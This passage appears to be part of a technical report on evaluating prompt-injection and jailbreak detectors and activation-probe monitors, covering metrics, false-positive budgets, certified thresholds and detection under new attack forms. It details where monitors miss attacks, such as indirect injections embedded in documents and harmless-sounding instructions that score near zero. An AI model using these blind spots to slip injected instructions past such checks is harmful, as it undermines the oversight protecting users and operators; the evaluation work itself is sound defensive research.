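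McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice of metric on the consequences of each kind of error. They recommend AUROC when those consequences are unknown or when misses are especially harmful, and precision-recall area when false positives have serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern. They warn that precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are common. In simulations with group base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by this area mostly improved results for the 5% group, and in one version it made them worse for the 1% group. On real datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups' base rates were similar and grew as the rates diverged.

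Much of the dispute rests on a misquoted source. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is the better score. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the curve but did not say that its area was the better score. Someone can accept their advice, and Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about precision, without accepting the claim that McDermott and colleagues refute.

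Precision-recall area is also hard to compare across moderator test sets, because a random moderator's area equals the share of attacks in the set, which the evaluator chooses. Random scores would give an area of about 0.90 on WildJailbreak's evaluation split, which is mostly attacks, 0.50 on a balanced set, and almost zero on ordinary traffic. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because the base rate is often unknown. TPR at a fixed FPR emphasizes the top of the ranking, as precision-recall area does, but evaluators can compare it across test sets with different shares of attacks.

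### Hand's objection to AUROC

The criticisms so far concern which part of the curve matters. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) makes the deeper criticism that AUROC measures different classifiers by different standards.

Suppose a false alarm and a miss each cause a fixed amount of harm, and let *c* be the false alarm's share of the combined harm. An operator who knows *c* can choose the threshold that minimizes total harm, and the harm that remains measures the moderator's performance. If *c* is unknown, the operator can average this minimum over plausible values of *c*. Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but one in which the moderator's own score distribution determines the weight on each value of *c*.

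Two moderators with different score distributions therefore get different weights. One moderator's AUROC might mainly reflect situations in which false alarms are far worse than misses, and the other's might mainly reflect situations in which they are about equally bad. Hand objects that the relative harm of the two errors depends on the application, not on the classifier. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. It is the fraction by which a classifier reduces the expected harm, compared with one that cannot separate the classes. In a credit-scoring example, AUROC and the H-measure ranked two classifiers in opposite orders.

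Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that operators always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because a threshold that is best on one dataset may not be best on the next. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen item, and that every balance of costs is equally likely. If the balance also takes account of how common each class is, the expected loss is

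(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The weights are now the same for every classifier, so the inconsistency disappears. Even a perfect classifier has a loss of 1/4, because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues also showed that the H-measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

The reply makes AUROC consistent, but it doesn't make the metric relevant to an operator with a false-positive budget. An operator who set the threshold at the score of a random prompt could flag anything from almost no traffic to almost all of it. The H-measure doesn't fit this operator well either, because it averages over many possible misclassification costs, while the operator has already decided how many false alarms are acceptable.

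Both sides agree that AUROC is a sound measure of ranking. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) maintain the objection but accept AUROC as a valid measure of how well scores separate two classes. They add that the pair-counting interpretation rarely matches the task, because items seldom arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. The same mismatch applies to moderation, where each prompt has to be judged by itself.

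### What AUROC is still useful for

AUROC is useful while developers are still choosing features or layers and haven't set a maximum false positive rate. It also uses the scores of all the prompts, so it is usually less sensitive to a few unusual benign prompts than TPR at 1% FPR.

Once a false-positive budget is set, AUROC helps explain a low TPR. If a family's AUROC is near or below 0.5, the moderator has probably not learned to recognise most of the family. If AUROC is above 0.9, as with MTK on SAA, most of the attacks outscore most benign prompts, and TPR is low because some benign prompts score higher still. Except for any that are really mislabelled attacks, these prompts may share a feature that the developers can train the moderator to ignore.

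An AUROC very close to 1 guarantees a high detection rate, but only over the whole set of attacks used to calculate it. A pooled AUROC of 0.999 ensures a TPR of at least 90% at an FPR of 1%. At that FPR, the moderator could still miss every prompt in a family that makes up a tenth of the pool.

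## Setting a threshold within a false-positive budget

A ROC curve shows every operating point a moderator can have, but a deployed moderator usually has one threshold and so operates at only one of them. Researchers and operators use several rules to choose that threshold, and these rules can give very different operating points for the same scores.

### Five rules applied to nine prompts

In the formulas below, π is the base rate of attacks, C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN is the cost of a miss, and α is the false-positive budget. The last three columns show each rule applied to the nine prompts from the earlier example.

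| Rule | What it does | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | flags scores of 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| Best F1 | maximizes 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.30 | 4/4 | 2/5 |
| Youden's index | maximizes TPR − FPR | 0.30 | 4/4 | 2/5 |
| Lowest expected cost (a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss) | minimizes C_FP(1 − π)FPR + C_FN π(1 − TPR) | 0.80 | 2/4 | 0 |
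| Budget (α = 20%) | maximizes TPR while FPR ≤ α | 0.60 | 3/4 | 1/5 |

An operator who installs a classifier and changes nothing gets the default threshold of 0.5, which needs no data. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that 0.5 is most likely not the best choice for a given task. Even a well-calibrated moderator can need a very different threshold, because developers often train on about as many attacks as benign prompts, and the ratio in use may differ. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), if the ratio of attacks to benign prompts was *r* in training and is *r*′ in use, the threshold should be *r*/(*r* + *r*′) when both kinds of error are equally bad. For a moderator trained on equal numbers and used where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the threshold should be 0.999.

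Maximizing F1 doesn't require estimating how harmful each type of error is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the classifier's maximum F1. A moderator whose maximum F1 is 0.80 should therefore flag every prompt with an attack probability of at least 0.40. They also showed that if a classifier gives every prompt the same score, flagging everything maximizes its expected F1.

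The best-F1 threshold also depends on the share of attacks in the data. If each of the five benign prompts in the example appeared ten times, the best threshold would move from 0.30 to 0.80, although the ROC curve would not change. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic, so tuning on them tends to set the threshold too low for ordinary use. When Shire and Kim tuned the ready-made detector ProtectAI for F1 on data that was about half attacks, its threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.002. F1 on the test set rose from 0.904 to 0.929, but the share of hard-benign prompts it flagged rose from 22% to 32%.

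Youden's index, TPR − FPR, is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. It doesn't depend on the mix of prompts, so repeating the benign prompts would leave its threshold at 0.30. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that the index treats the two errors equally only when the base rate is 50%, though researchers often describe it as always doing so. It gives the same threshold as the expected-cost rule when a miss counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm, which is 999 times as much at one attack per 1,000 prompts. Smits accepts such a balance for a medical screening test whose only consequence is a visit to a doctor. It might also suit a moderator that sends flagged prompts to a second check, but it is a strong assumption for one that blocks them.

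The expected-cost rule weighs false alarms against misses by predicting the class with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives its general form. If probabilities are calibrated to the operator's own traffic, the rule flags a prompt when its attack probability exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), which is 0.8 if a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss. If the scores are not calibrated, the operator can calculate the total cost at every threshold on a validation set and pick the lowest, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but operators may struggle to say how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one successful jailbreak, and they rarely know the base rate.

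The budget rule maximizes the TPR while keeping the FPR within a set budget. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion, and *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* presents it as the approach for cases where the base rate is unknown. Lowering the threshold never reduces the TPR, so the solution is the lowest threshold that meets the budget. The rule is well suited to moderators because this threshold depends only on benign prompts. Adding another attack family to the test set changes the reported TPR but not the threshold.

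The rule's weakness is that it sets no minimum TPR. An operator who worries more about misses than false alarms could instead cap the miss rate and use the scores of attack prompts to choose the threshold. The cap would hold only for attacks like the ones used to choose it.

### How base rates affect the budget

The budget should reflect how many false flags the operator can tolerate. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its moderator has a TPR of 90%. The moderator flags 900 of the attacks, and the FPR determines how many of the 999,000 benign prompts it also flags.

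| FPR | True flags | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The general formula is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

At an FPR of 1%, catching every attack would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance. Shire and Kim found the same pattern for their fine-tuned DeBERTa detector, whose precision would fall from 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

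The table is optimistic in keeping TPR at 90% as FPR falls. If TPR fell to 45% at an FPR of 0.1%, precision would be 31% instead of 47%, and the moderator would miss 550 attacks instead of 100.

A precision of 8% may still be acceptable, because a flagged prompt is then about 80 times as likely to be an attack as a randomly chosen one. The moderator could therefore work well as a fast first filter that sends 1.1% of traffic to a slower, more accurate check. But if it blocks prompts outright, it rejects 9,990 harmless requests for every 900 attacks it stops.

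### Setting the threshold from benign scores

To apply a budget of 1%, the evaluator scores a set of benign prompts, called the threshold-setting set, and places the threshold so that 1% of the scores are at or above it. With 500 prompts, the threshold is the fifth-highest score.

*IDEA* (2026), which detects hidden malicious behaviour in agents that operate apps, uses a slightly more careful version. Its threshold is the score ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where *n* is the number of benign scores, α is the false-positive budget, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 scores and a budget of 1%, this is the 496th score from the bottom, again the fifth from the top. The *n* + 1 accounts for the new input. If that input comes from the same source as the 500, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing above the fifth-highest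 score is 5/501, just under 1%. With the same budget and fewer than 99 benign scores, the formula gives a rank that does not exist, so *IDEA* sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

Tied scores can make it impossible to match the budget exactly. If 3% of benign prompts share the highest possible score, a threshold at that score flags all of them, and any higher threshold flags nothing. *IDEA* flags only scores strictly above the threshold, which keeps false positives within the budget but can leave part of it unused. Ties can also sharply reduce detection. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. At a budget of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

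The evaluator then has to measure the realised FPR on different benign prompts, because on the threshold-setting set it is 1% by construction, whatever the moderator's quality. A second set of 500 prompts from the same source would produce between 1 and 12 false alarms about 94% of the time, so a realised FPR from 0.2% to 2.4% would be unsurprising. Choosing a threshold by its results on the test attacks also inflates the reported detection rate. *GuardNet* (2026), which reports that a threshold sweep raised its prompt-injection detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, warns against tuning on the final test set for this reason.

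The threshold-setting prompts must also be absent from the moderator's training data. A classifier tends to give lower scores to benign prompts it was trained on than to new ones, so a threshold based on training prompts would be too low. *IDEA* separates all three sets by application, so no application appears in more than one.

### How many benign prompts a budget needs

Five false alarms among 500 new prompts give a realised FPR of 1%, but the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty and works well for small percentages. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

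(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 5 false alarms in 500, this gives an interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%, and for 50 in 5,000, about 0.8% to 1.3%. *IDEA* uses the slightly wider Clopper–Pearson interval, and treats a detector as consistent with its budget if the lower end of the interval is no higher than the budget. This criterion is easy to meet on a small test, since 5 false alarms in 500 would be consistent even with a budget of 0.5%.

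Many operators will want high confidence before deployment that the true FPR is within the budget. The simple quantile procedure does not provide this. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation in which a threshold was set on each of 1,000 generated datasets for an FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR within that limit, and cross-validation did no better.

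Their remedy is to use a higher score as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* benign scores. It is too low if fewer than *k* of those scores came from the top α of the benign distribution, and the probability of this is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The evaluator picks the largest *k* for which this probability is at most δ, the accepted risk of exceeding the budget. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it does require the benign prompts to be independent and to come from the same source as future traffic. The following figures are for a budget of 1%.

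| Benign prompts | False alarms allowed, simple quantile | False alarms allowed, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 | no threshold possible |
| 299 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 39 |

With 500 prompts, a threshold set at the fifth-highest score has about a 44% chance of being too low to stay within the false-positive budget, so 95% confidence requires the second-highest score. The two procedures give closer thresholds as the set grows, so a larger set allows a lower threshold and more detections at the same confidence.

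The strictest available choice is the highest benign score, *k* = 1. It is too low only if none of the *n* scores came from the top α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a budget of 5% needs at least 59 independent benign prompts, 1% needs 299, and 0.1% needs 2,995. The earlier figure of about 370 for 1% is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a risk of only 2.5% on the upper side. Tong and colleagues swap the minimums for two other cases. A budget of 10% with δ = 0.05 needs 29 prompts, and a budget of 5% with δ = 0.1 needs 45.

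These minimums are enough to certify a threshold, but that threshold may not be useful. With exactly 299 prompts, a single odd but harmless prompt can set the threshold above the scores of most attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues set some of their thresholds using 200 curated prompts, which is enough to certify a 5% budget but not a 1% budget. Even the highest of 200 scores has a 13% chance of being too low to keep the false-positive rate within 1%.

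### What counts as one alarm

A false-positive rate also needs a unit. A moderator may check a conversation after every message, or an agent after every step, so one user's task can involve many checks and a single false alarm may be enough to interrupt it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly the risk grows. If each check has a false-positive rate of *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

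1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 5% per check, this is 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

Checks on the same task are rarely independent. With ten checks per task and a 5% false-positive rate per check, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if all ten checks always give the same result, to 50%, if no two ever raise a false alarm on the same task. An evaluator cannot tell from the rate per check alone where a moderator falls in this range.

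The evaluator can solve this by treating each benign task as one unit, recording its highest score and applying the quantile procedure to these maxima. The scores within a task can then be correlated in any way, but the tasks must still be independent of each other. The drawback is that a set with thousands of scored steps may provide only a few dozen maxima for setting a threshold.

### Low detection at certified thresholds

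Gao applied this approach, with 95% confidence, to probes for four predictions: whether an input was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent in the AgentDojo benchmark would carry out an injected instruction, and whether a web agent would fail its task. Only the AgentDojo prediction is about attacks, but all four need a threshold with few false alarms.

| Prediction | Negative units for setting the threshold | AUROC per unit | FPR / TPR, 5% budget | FPR / TPR, 10% budget |
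| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes input | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Injection carried out | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Task failure | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first two probes stayed within both budgets but missed many cases despite their high AUROCs, partly because small samples require cautious thresholds. With 69 negative units, the threshold for a 5% budget had to be the highest score among them, and the realised FPR was only 1.0%. More data would probably not have raised the refusal probe's TPR to 80%, the minimum Gao had set for a useful monitor. When Gao tried an uncertified threshold for the probe's 5% budget, TPR rose only to 74.8%.

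Training the refusal probe to maximize partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10% lowered its overall AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised TPR at the 10% budget to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt aimed at 5% lowered TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results and treats it as exploratory.

The unit in the AgentDojo test was a case of ten attempts at the same task. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request instead of reading only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction at least once.

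The AUROC and the detection count use different units. The AUROC is for individual attempts, while the detection count is for whole cases, where the threshold has to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt out of as many as ten. The 38 cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned, and Gao labelled the result as having insufficient support. The 95% interval for zero detections out of 38 extends to about 9%. The main probe also had low detection, catching only two of the 38 cases.

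The number of attempts per case also affected detection. A comparison monitor that used the visible text instead of activations caught 5 of 14 positive cases when each case had one attempt, but 2 of 38 when each had ten. Gao reset the thresholds for each version. These counts are too small for a precise comparison, but a detection rate measured on single attempts does not apply to a system that retries.

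At the 10% budget, the main AgentDojo probe had false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation. The two sets of cases probably differed, and a certified threshold does not protect against such a difference.

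A monitor can also meet the budget on average while most of its false alarms fall in one group of tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor had an FPR of 2.7% across all AgentDojo cases, but its two false alarms were both in tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where the FPR was 14.3%.

The web-agent test had only 23 independent task templates as negative units, too few to set a finite threshold. A 5% false-positive budget required 59, and a 10% budget required 29. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold at infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting the resulting FPR of 0% as a success would have been misleading. The test data contained 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same template were not independent, so they could not be counted as separate units.

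### When no threshold meets both targets

Collecting more benign prompts makes a threshold more reliable but does not change how the moderator ranks prompts. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim tested whether any threshold gave their detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and an FPR of at most 10% on hard-benign prompts. They swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for the two fine-tuned encoders and a simpler classifier based on word frequencies, each trained five times with different random seeds.

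No detector met both targets at any threshold or with any seed. The table gives each detector's lowest FPR on hard-benign prompts from public collections, with F1 kept at 0.95 or above.

| Detector | Tuned thresholds across seeds | Lowest hard-benign FPR with F1 ≥ 0.95 (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.010 to 0.904 | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 27.7% |
| Word frequencies | 0.518 | 24.1% |

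Each threshold was tuned to maximize F1 on validation data. DeBERTa's ranged from 0.010 to 0.904, yet its F1 on the test set was about 0.988 with every seed. F1 hardly changed across a wide range of thresholds, so small differences between training runs determined which threshold scored highest. A tuned threshold of 0.904 is therefore not evidence of a stricter detector than one of 0.010. An operator needs to know the FPR and TPR at the threshold.

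The detectors failed because many of the harmless prompts had very high scores. In one of the DeBERTa runs, 32% of the hard-benign prompts scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1, leaving about 5% in between. A moderate change in the threshold would have let through hardly any of the harmless prompts that were blocked.

Better probability calibration would not have helped either. A strictly increasing recalibration leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so it cannot raise TPR at a given FPR. Shire and Kim tried one that roughly halved their detectors' calibration error, but the detectors still flagged exactly the same share of hard-benign prompts at a threshold of 0.5. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors with the best F1 were not always the best at strict false-positive limits and attributed this largely to poor calibration, but it did not test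 calibration directly.

Shire and Kim built the hard-benign set as a stress test. On the ordinary test set, the DeBERTa detector caught 98.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, so an evaluator who had only that set's benign prompts would have concluded that the detector easily met a 1% budget.

A service's FPR depends on how often its users send benign prompts like the hard ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts and 31.4% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections. If 5% of a service's benign traffic resembled the hard-benign prompts, its overall FPR would be 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 31.4%, or about 2.7%. An operator who set the threshold using only ordinary benign prompts would expect an FPR of 1.2%, less than half that rate.

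## Testing a fixed threshold on new kinds of attack

Operators rarely change a threshold once they have set it, but attackers keep changing their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak classifier once, on prompts from the start of the study period, and its quality declined as newer jailbreaks replaced older ones. The paper proposes regular retraining, such as every week. To estimate before deployment how much detection a moderator might lose, an evaluator can freeze its threshold and test it on kinds of attack that were not used to set that threshold.

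### The frozen-threshold test

The test has four steps.

1. Set a threshold on a source set of benign prompts, for example at an FPR of 1%.
2. Freeze the threshold.
3. Apply it to each new attack set, together with benign prompts of the same form, such as ordinary emails for injections hidden in emails.
4. Report TPR, FPR and AUROC side by side for each set, along with the TPR after re-setting the threshold to the same budget on the new benign prompts.

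Without the second step, an evaluator could tune the threshold separately for each benchmark, which an operator facing unknown attacks cannot do. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) call this tuning a systematic weakness of published evaluations. They instead apply one threshold, chosen for the best F1 with an FPR of at most 1%, to 16 public benchmarks containing 12,111 samples. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tests a frozen threshold on every shifted set and also reports the TPR at preset FPRs from the ROC curve.

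### Ranking failures and misplaced thresholds

Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold can cause a low TPR on a new set. The nine prompts from the earlier example can serve as a source set, with the threshold frozen at 0.5 and a budget of 20%. In one new set, every score is halved. In the other, the benign prompts keep their scores, but the attacks score no higher on average than the benign prompts.

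| Set | Attack scores | Benign scores | AUROC | TPR / FPR at 0.5 | TPR / FPR after re-setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.85 | 3/4, 1/5 | unchanged |
| All scores halved | 0.475, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.85 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 1/5 |
| Attacks score lower | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0, 1/5 | 1/4, 1/5 |

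The frozen threshold catches no attacks in either new set. When all scores are halved, AUROC stays at 0.85, and a threshold of 0.30 restores the original detection rate. When only the attacks score lower, AUROC falls to 0.50, and no threshold within the budget catches more than one attack in four.

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a new threshold will repair detection, as MTK's results on the suffix family SAA showed. The FPR on the new benign prompts is therefore as informative as the AUROC. If the FPR is below the budget, the operator can lower the threshold and catch at least as many attacks. If it equals the budget, catching more attacks means accepting more false alarms. If it is above the budget, the operator has to raise the threshold, and detection will fall or stay the same.

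### Three detectors and a judge

Biswas ran this test on three released prompt-injection detectors and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each threshold to give an FPR of 1% on the 399 benign prompts in a set of direct injections, which are attacks typed straight into the prompt. The detectors' thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger PromptGuard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one.

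There were five test conditions. The first was the direct set itself, with 263 attacks, and the second was a set of 396 jailbreaks. The third and fourth used indirect injections, in which the instruction sits inside a document. In the harmful set, 60 documents contained scams or misinformation. In the hijack set, 150 documents contained instructions that changed the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in another language. The two sets shared 778 benign documents. The fifth condition, NotInject, had 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

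The indirect sets took several attempts to build. Biswas first scored the injected instructions without their documents, although a deployed detector would receive both together. A later version used all the attack categories in the benchmark BIPIA, but many of these were harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, that a detector could reasonably allow. The final version excludes them.

Each cell below gives TPR / FPR / AUROC at the frozen threshold.

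| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | PromptGuard 2 (86M) | PromptGuard 2 (22M) | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct (source) | 45.2% / 1.0% / 0.882 | 46.8% / 1.0% / 0.942 | 16.3% / 1.0% / 0.777 | 68.8% / 1.0% / 0.960 |
| Jailbreaks | 86.4% / 1.3% / 0.986 | 99.0% / 16.6% / 0.993 | 91.7% / 19.6% / 0.955 | 91.9% / 8.8% / 0.961 |
| Indirect, harmful | 35.0% / 39.7% / 0.444 | 78.3% / 14.5% / 0.894 | 10.0% / 2.7% / 0.694 | 53.3% / 0.1% / 0.929 |
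| Indirect, hijack | 30.7% / 39.7% / 0.424 | 30.7% / 14.5% / 0.625 | 3.3% / 2.7% / 0.585 | 19.5% / 0.1% / 0.909 |
| NotInject (benign only) | FPR 46.0% | FPR 19.2% | FPR 13.0% | FPR 2.9% |

All four moderators did well on jailbreaks, although three of them flagged far more than 1% of the benign prompts in that set. All four did worst on the hijack set, for different reasons. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424, so it tended to score ordinary documents above documents with an injection. The judge had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks, because it gave lower scores to documents in general and the threshold taken from direct prompts was too high for them. That threshold flagged only about one benign document in 778.

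By TPR alone, the judge looks worse on this set than ProtectAI-v2, whose higher TPR came with an even higher FPR.

The indirect results come from a single benchmark, and the injection was always at the end of the document. The inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens. The harmful set is small, so the 95% interval for the larger PromptGuard 2's TPR runs from 67% to 88%.

### What a new threshold repairs

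Biswas also reset the threshold for each of the three detectors to give an FPR of 1% on the benign documents. This measures the best an operator could do if they accepted that FPR.

| Detector and attack set | AUROC | TPR / FPR, frozen threshold | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M), harmful | 0.894 | 78.3% / 14.5% | 31.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M), hijack | 0.625 | 30.7% / 14.5% | 4.0% |
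| PromptGuard 2 (22M), hijack | 0.585 | 3.3% / 2.7% | 0% |
| ProtectAI-v2, harmful | 0.444 | 35.0% / 39.7% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2, hijack | 0.424 | 30.7% / 39.7% | 0.7% |

Detection fell in every row because the frozen thresholds had allowed more false alarms than the budget permitted. Biswas concludes that no operating point makes these detectors effective on indirect injections. That is right for ProtectAI-v2, but too strong for the larger PromptGuard 2 on the harmful set. An operator who accepted false alarms on 14.5% of documents would catch 78.3% of those attacks.

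Biswas attributes the judge's failure on the hijack set entirely to the threshold, but did not test this by resetting it. Lowering the threshold until about seven of the 778 benign documents were flagged would raise the FPR to 1% and probably raise the TPR above 19.5%, though how far is uncertain. For an AUROC of 0.909, the normal model from earlier predicts a TPR of 33% at that FPR. This may be too low, since the model predicts only 11% at an FPR of 0.1%, where the judge caught 19.5%. The larger PromptGuard 2, with a similar AUROC of 0.894 on the harmful set, caught 31.7% at 1% FPR. So the judge could well miss more than half of the hijack attacks even with its threshold reset for a 1% FPR. At an FPR of 5%, the normal model predicts a TPR of 60%. Without the normal model, the AUROC guarantees a TPR of 50% only once the FPR reaches about 18%.

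Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested re-set thresholds on a larger scale, running fifteen detectors on BIPIA and on the outputs of tools used by AI agents. Liu set each threshold at 1% FPR on the same benign texts used for the test, which favours the detectors. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in the agent benchmark AgentDojo. At its default threshold it caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections but flagged 20% of the benign outputs. It gave a score of 1.00 to one harmless output, a message confirming a password change. As with PromptGuard 2, an operator could get useful detection here only by accepting many false alarms.

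### What makes an attack new to a moderator

An attack can be new in its wording or in the form in which it arrives. Liu's audit of PIGuard's training data separates the two. The data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with the emails, tables and code around the attacks, which helps to explain the 95.1%. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the outputs of shopping tools, PIGuard did no better on the instructions it had trained on. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing them and 55.8% of the others.

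Biswas found a similar effect of context. Harmless-sounding instructions averaged a ProtectAI-v2 score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so length was not the cause. The larger PromptGuard 2 scored these instructions near zero in both cases and reacted more to harmful wording. Both detectors therefore miss harmless-sounding injections, even though these still redirect the model.

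The topic and format of a prompt also affect how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim trained a DistilBERT detector that, at its frozen threshold, caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code but nearly all other attacks.

Performance drops only slightly on some new attacks. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the encoder BERT on all but one category of jailbreak and tested it on the category left out, repeating this for five categories.

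| Category left out | AUROC | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superior model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 1.00 | 100% |
| Character role-play | 0.99 | 96% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 92% |

With every category in the training data, average AUROC was 0.997 and average TPR was 98.3%. Leaving out a category hardly changed AUROC, but the miss rate for ethical appeals was 8% instead of 1.7%. The test was fairly easy. Three of the categories belong to one broader group, so the classifier had still trained on attacks similar to each of them. People labelled only ten of the ethical appeals. A classifier that was just over 80% accurate labelled the rest, so some examples of a "new" category may have remained in the training data. The researchers don't report the FPR for these tests, so it's unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught the missed attacks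 while keeping the FPR within a set limit.

### Severity and calibration error

Some applications use a moderator's score for more than a yes-or-no decision. They might treat a very low score as evidence that a text is safe, and send texts with middling scores to a person or a slower model. For these systems it matters how low the missed attacks score. Biswas measures this with severity, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the score. A severity near 1 means the missed attacks scored close to 0.

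Severity was between 0.990 and 0.999 for the three detectors wherever they missed at least ten attacks, and 1.000 for the judge, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Severity varied so little largely because missed attacks score below the threshold *t*, which keeps severity above 1 − *t*. With a threshold of 0.004, it must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this limit and reports that the missed attacks scored, on average, between two and thirty times lower than the threshold. Regardless of this limit, a rule that sends uncertain cases, such as scores between 0.3 and 0.7, to a person would not send any of these missed attacks.

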